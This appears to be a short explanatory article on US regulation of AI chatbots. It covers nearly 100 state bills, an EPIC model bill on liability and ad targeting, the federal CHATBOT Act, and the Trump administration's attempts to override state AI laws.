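Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, with more on the way. He argues that they could create a patchwork of laws that is hard for companies to follow and does little for children. EPIC and two other advocacy groups have written a model bill, already introduced in several states, that would make companies liable for injuries and stop them from using chats to target advertising.

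Most bills never become law, so the number of bills overstates the problem. Many differences between state laws are also easy to handle. A company whose chatbot reminds every user once an hour that it is an AI would satisfy a law requiring a reminder every three hours. Conflicts are more likely over privacy, for instance if one state required a company to alert parents and another gave teenagers a right to confidential advice. A large company can pay lawyers to work out how to comply, but a small one may leave a state instead.

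A single federal law would solve this, and some proposals are close to what Ambrose wants. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. The bill does not appear to have passed.

The Trump administration has tried to overturn state AI laws without a federal replacement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on them. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law overriding many of them. Miller and Swift reported that efforts to block state legislation were faltering by June 2026.

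Under the December order, the proposed federal law should not override state child-safety rules. California's protections for minors would therefore probably survive such a law, but New York's required notices to adults every three hours might not.
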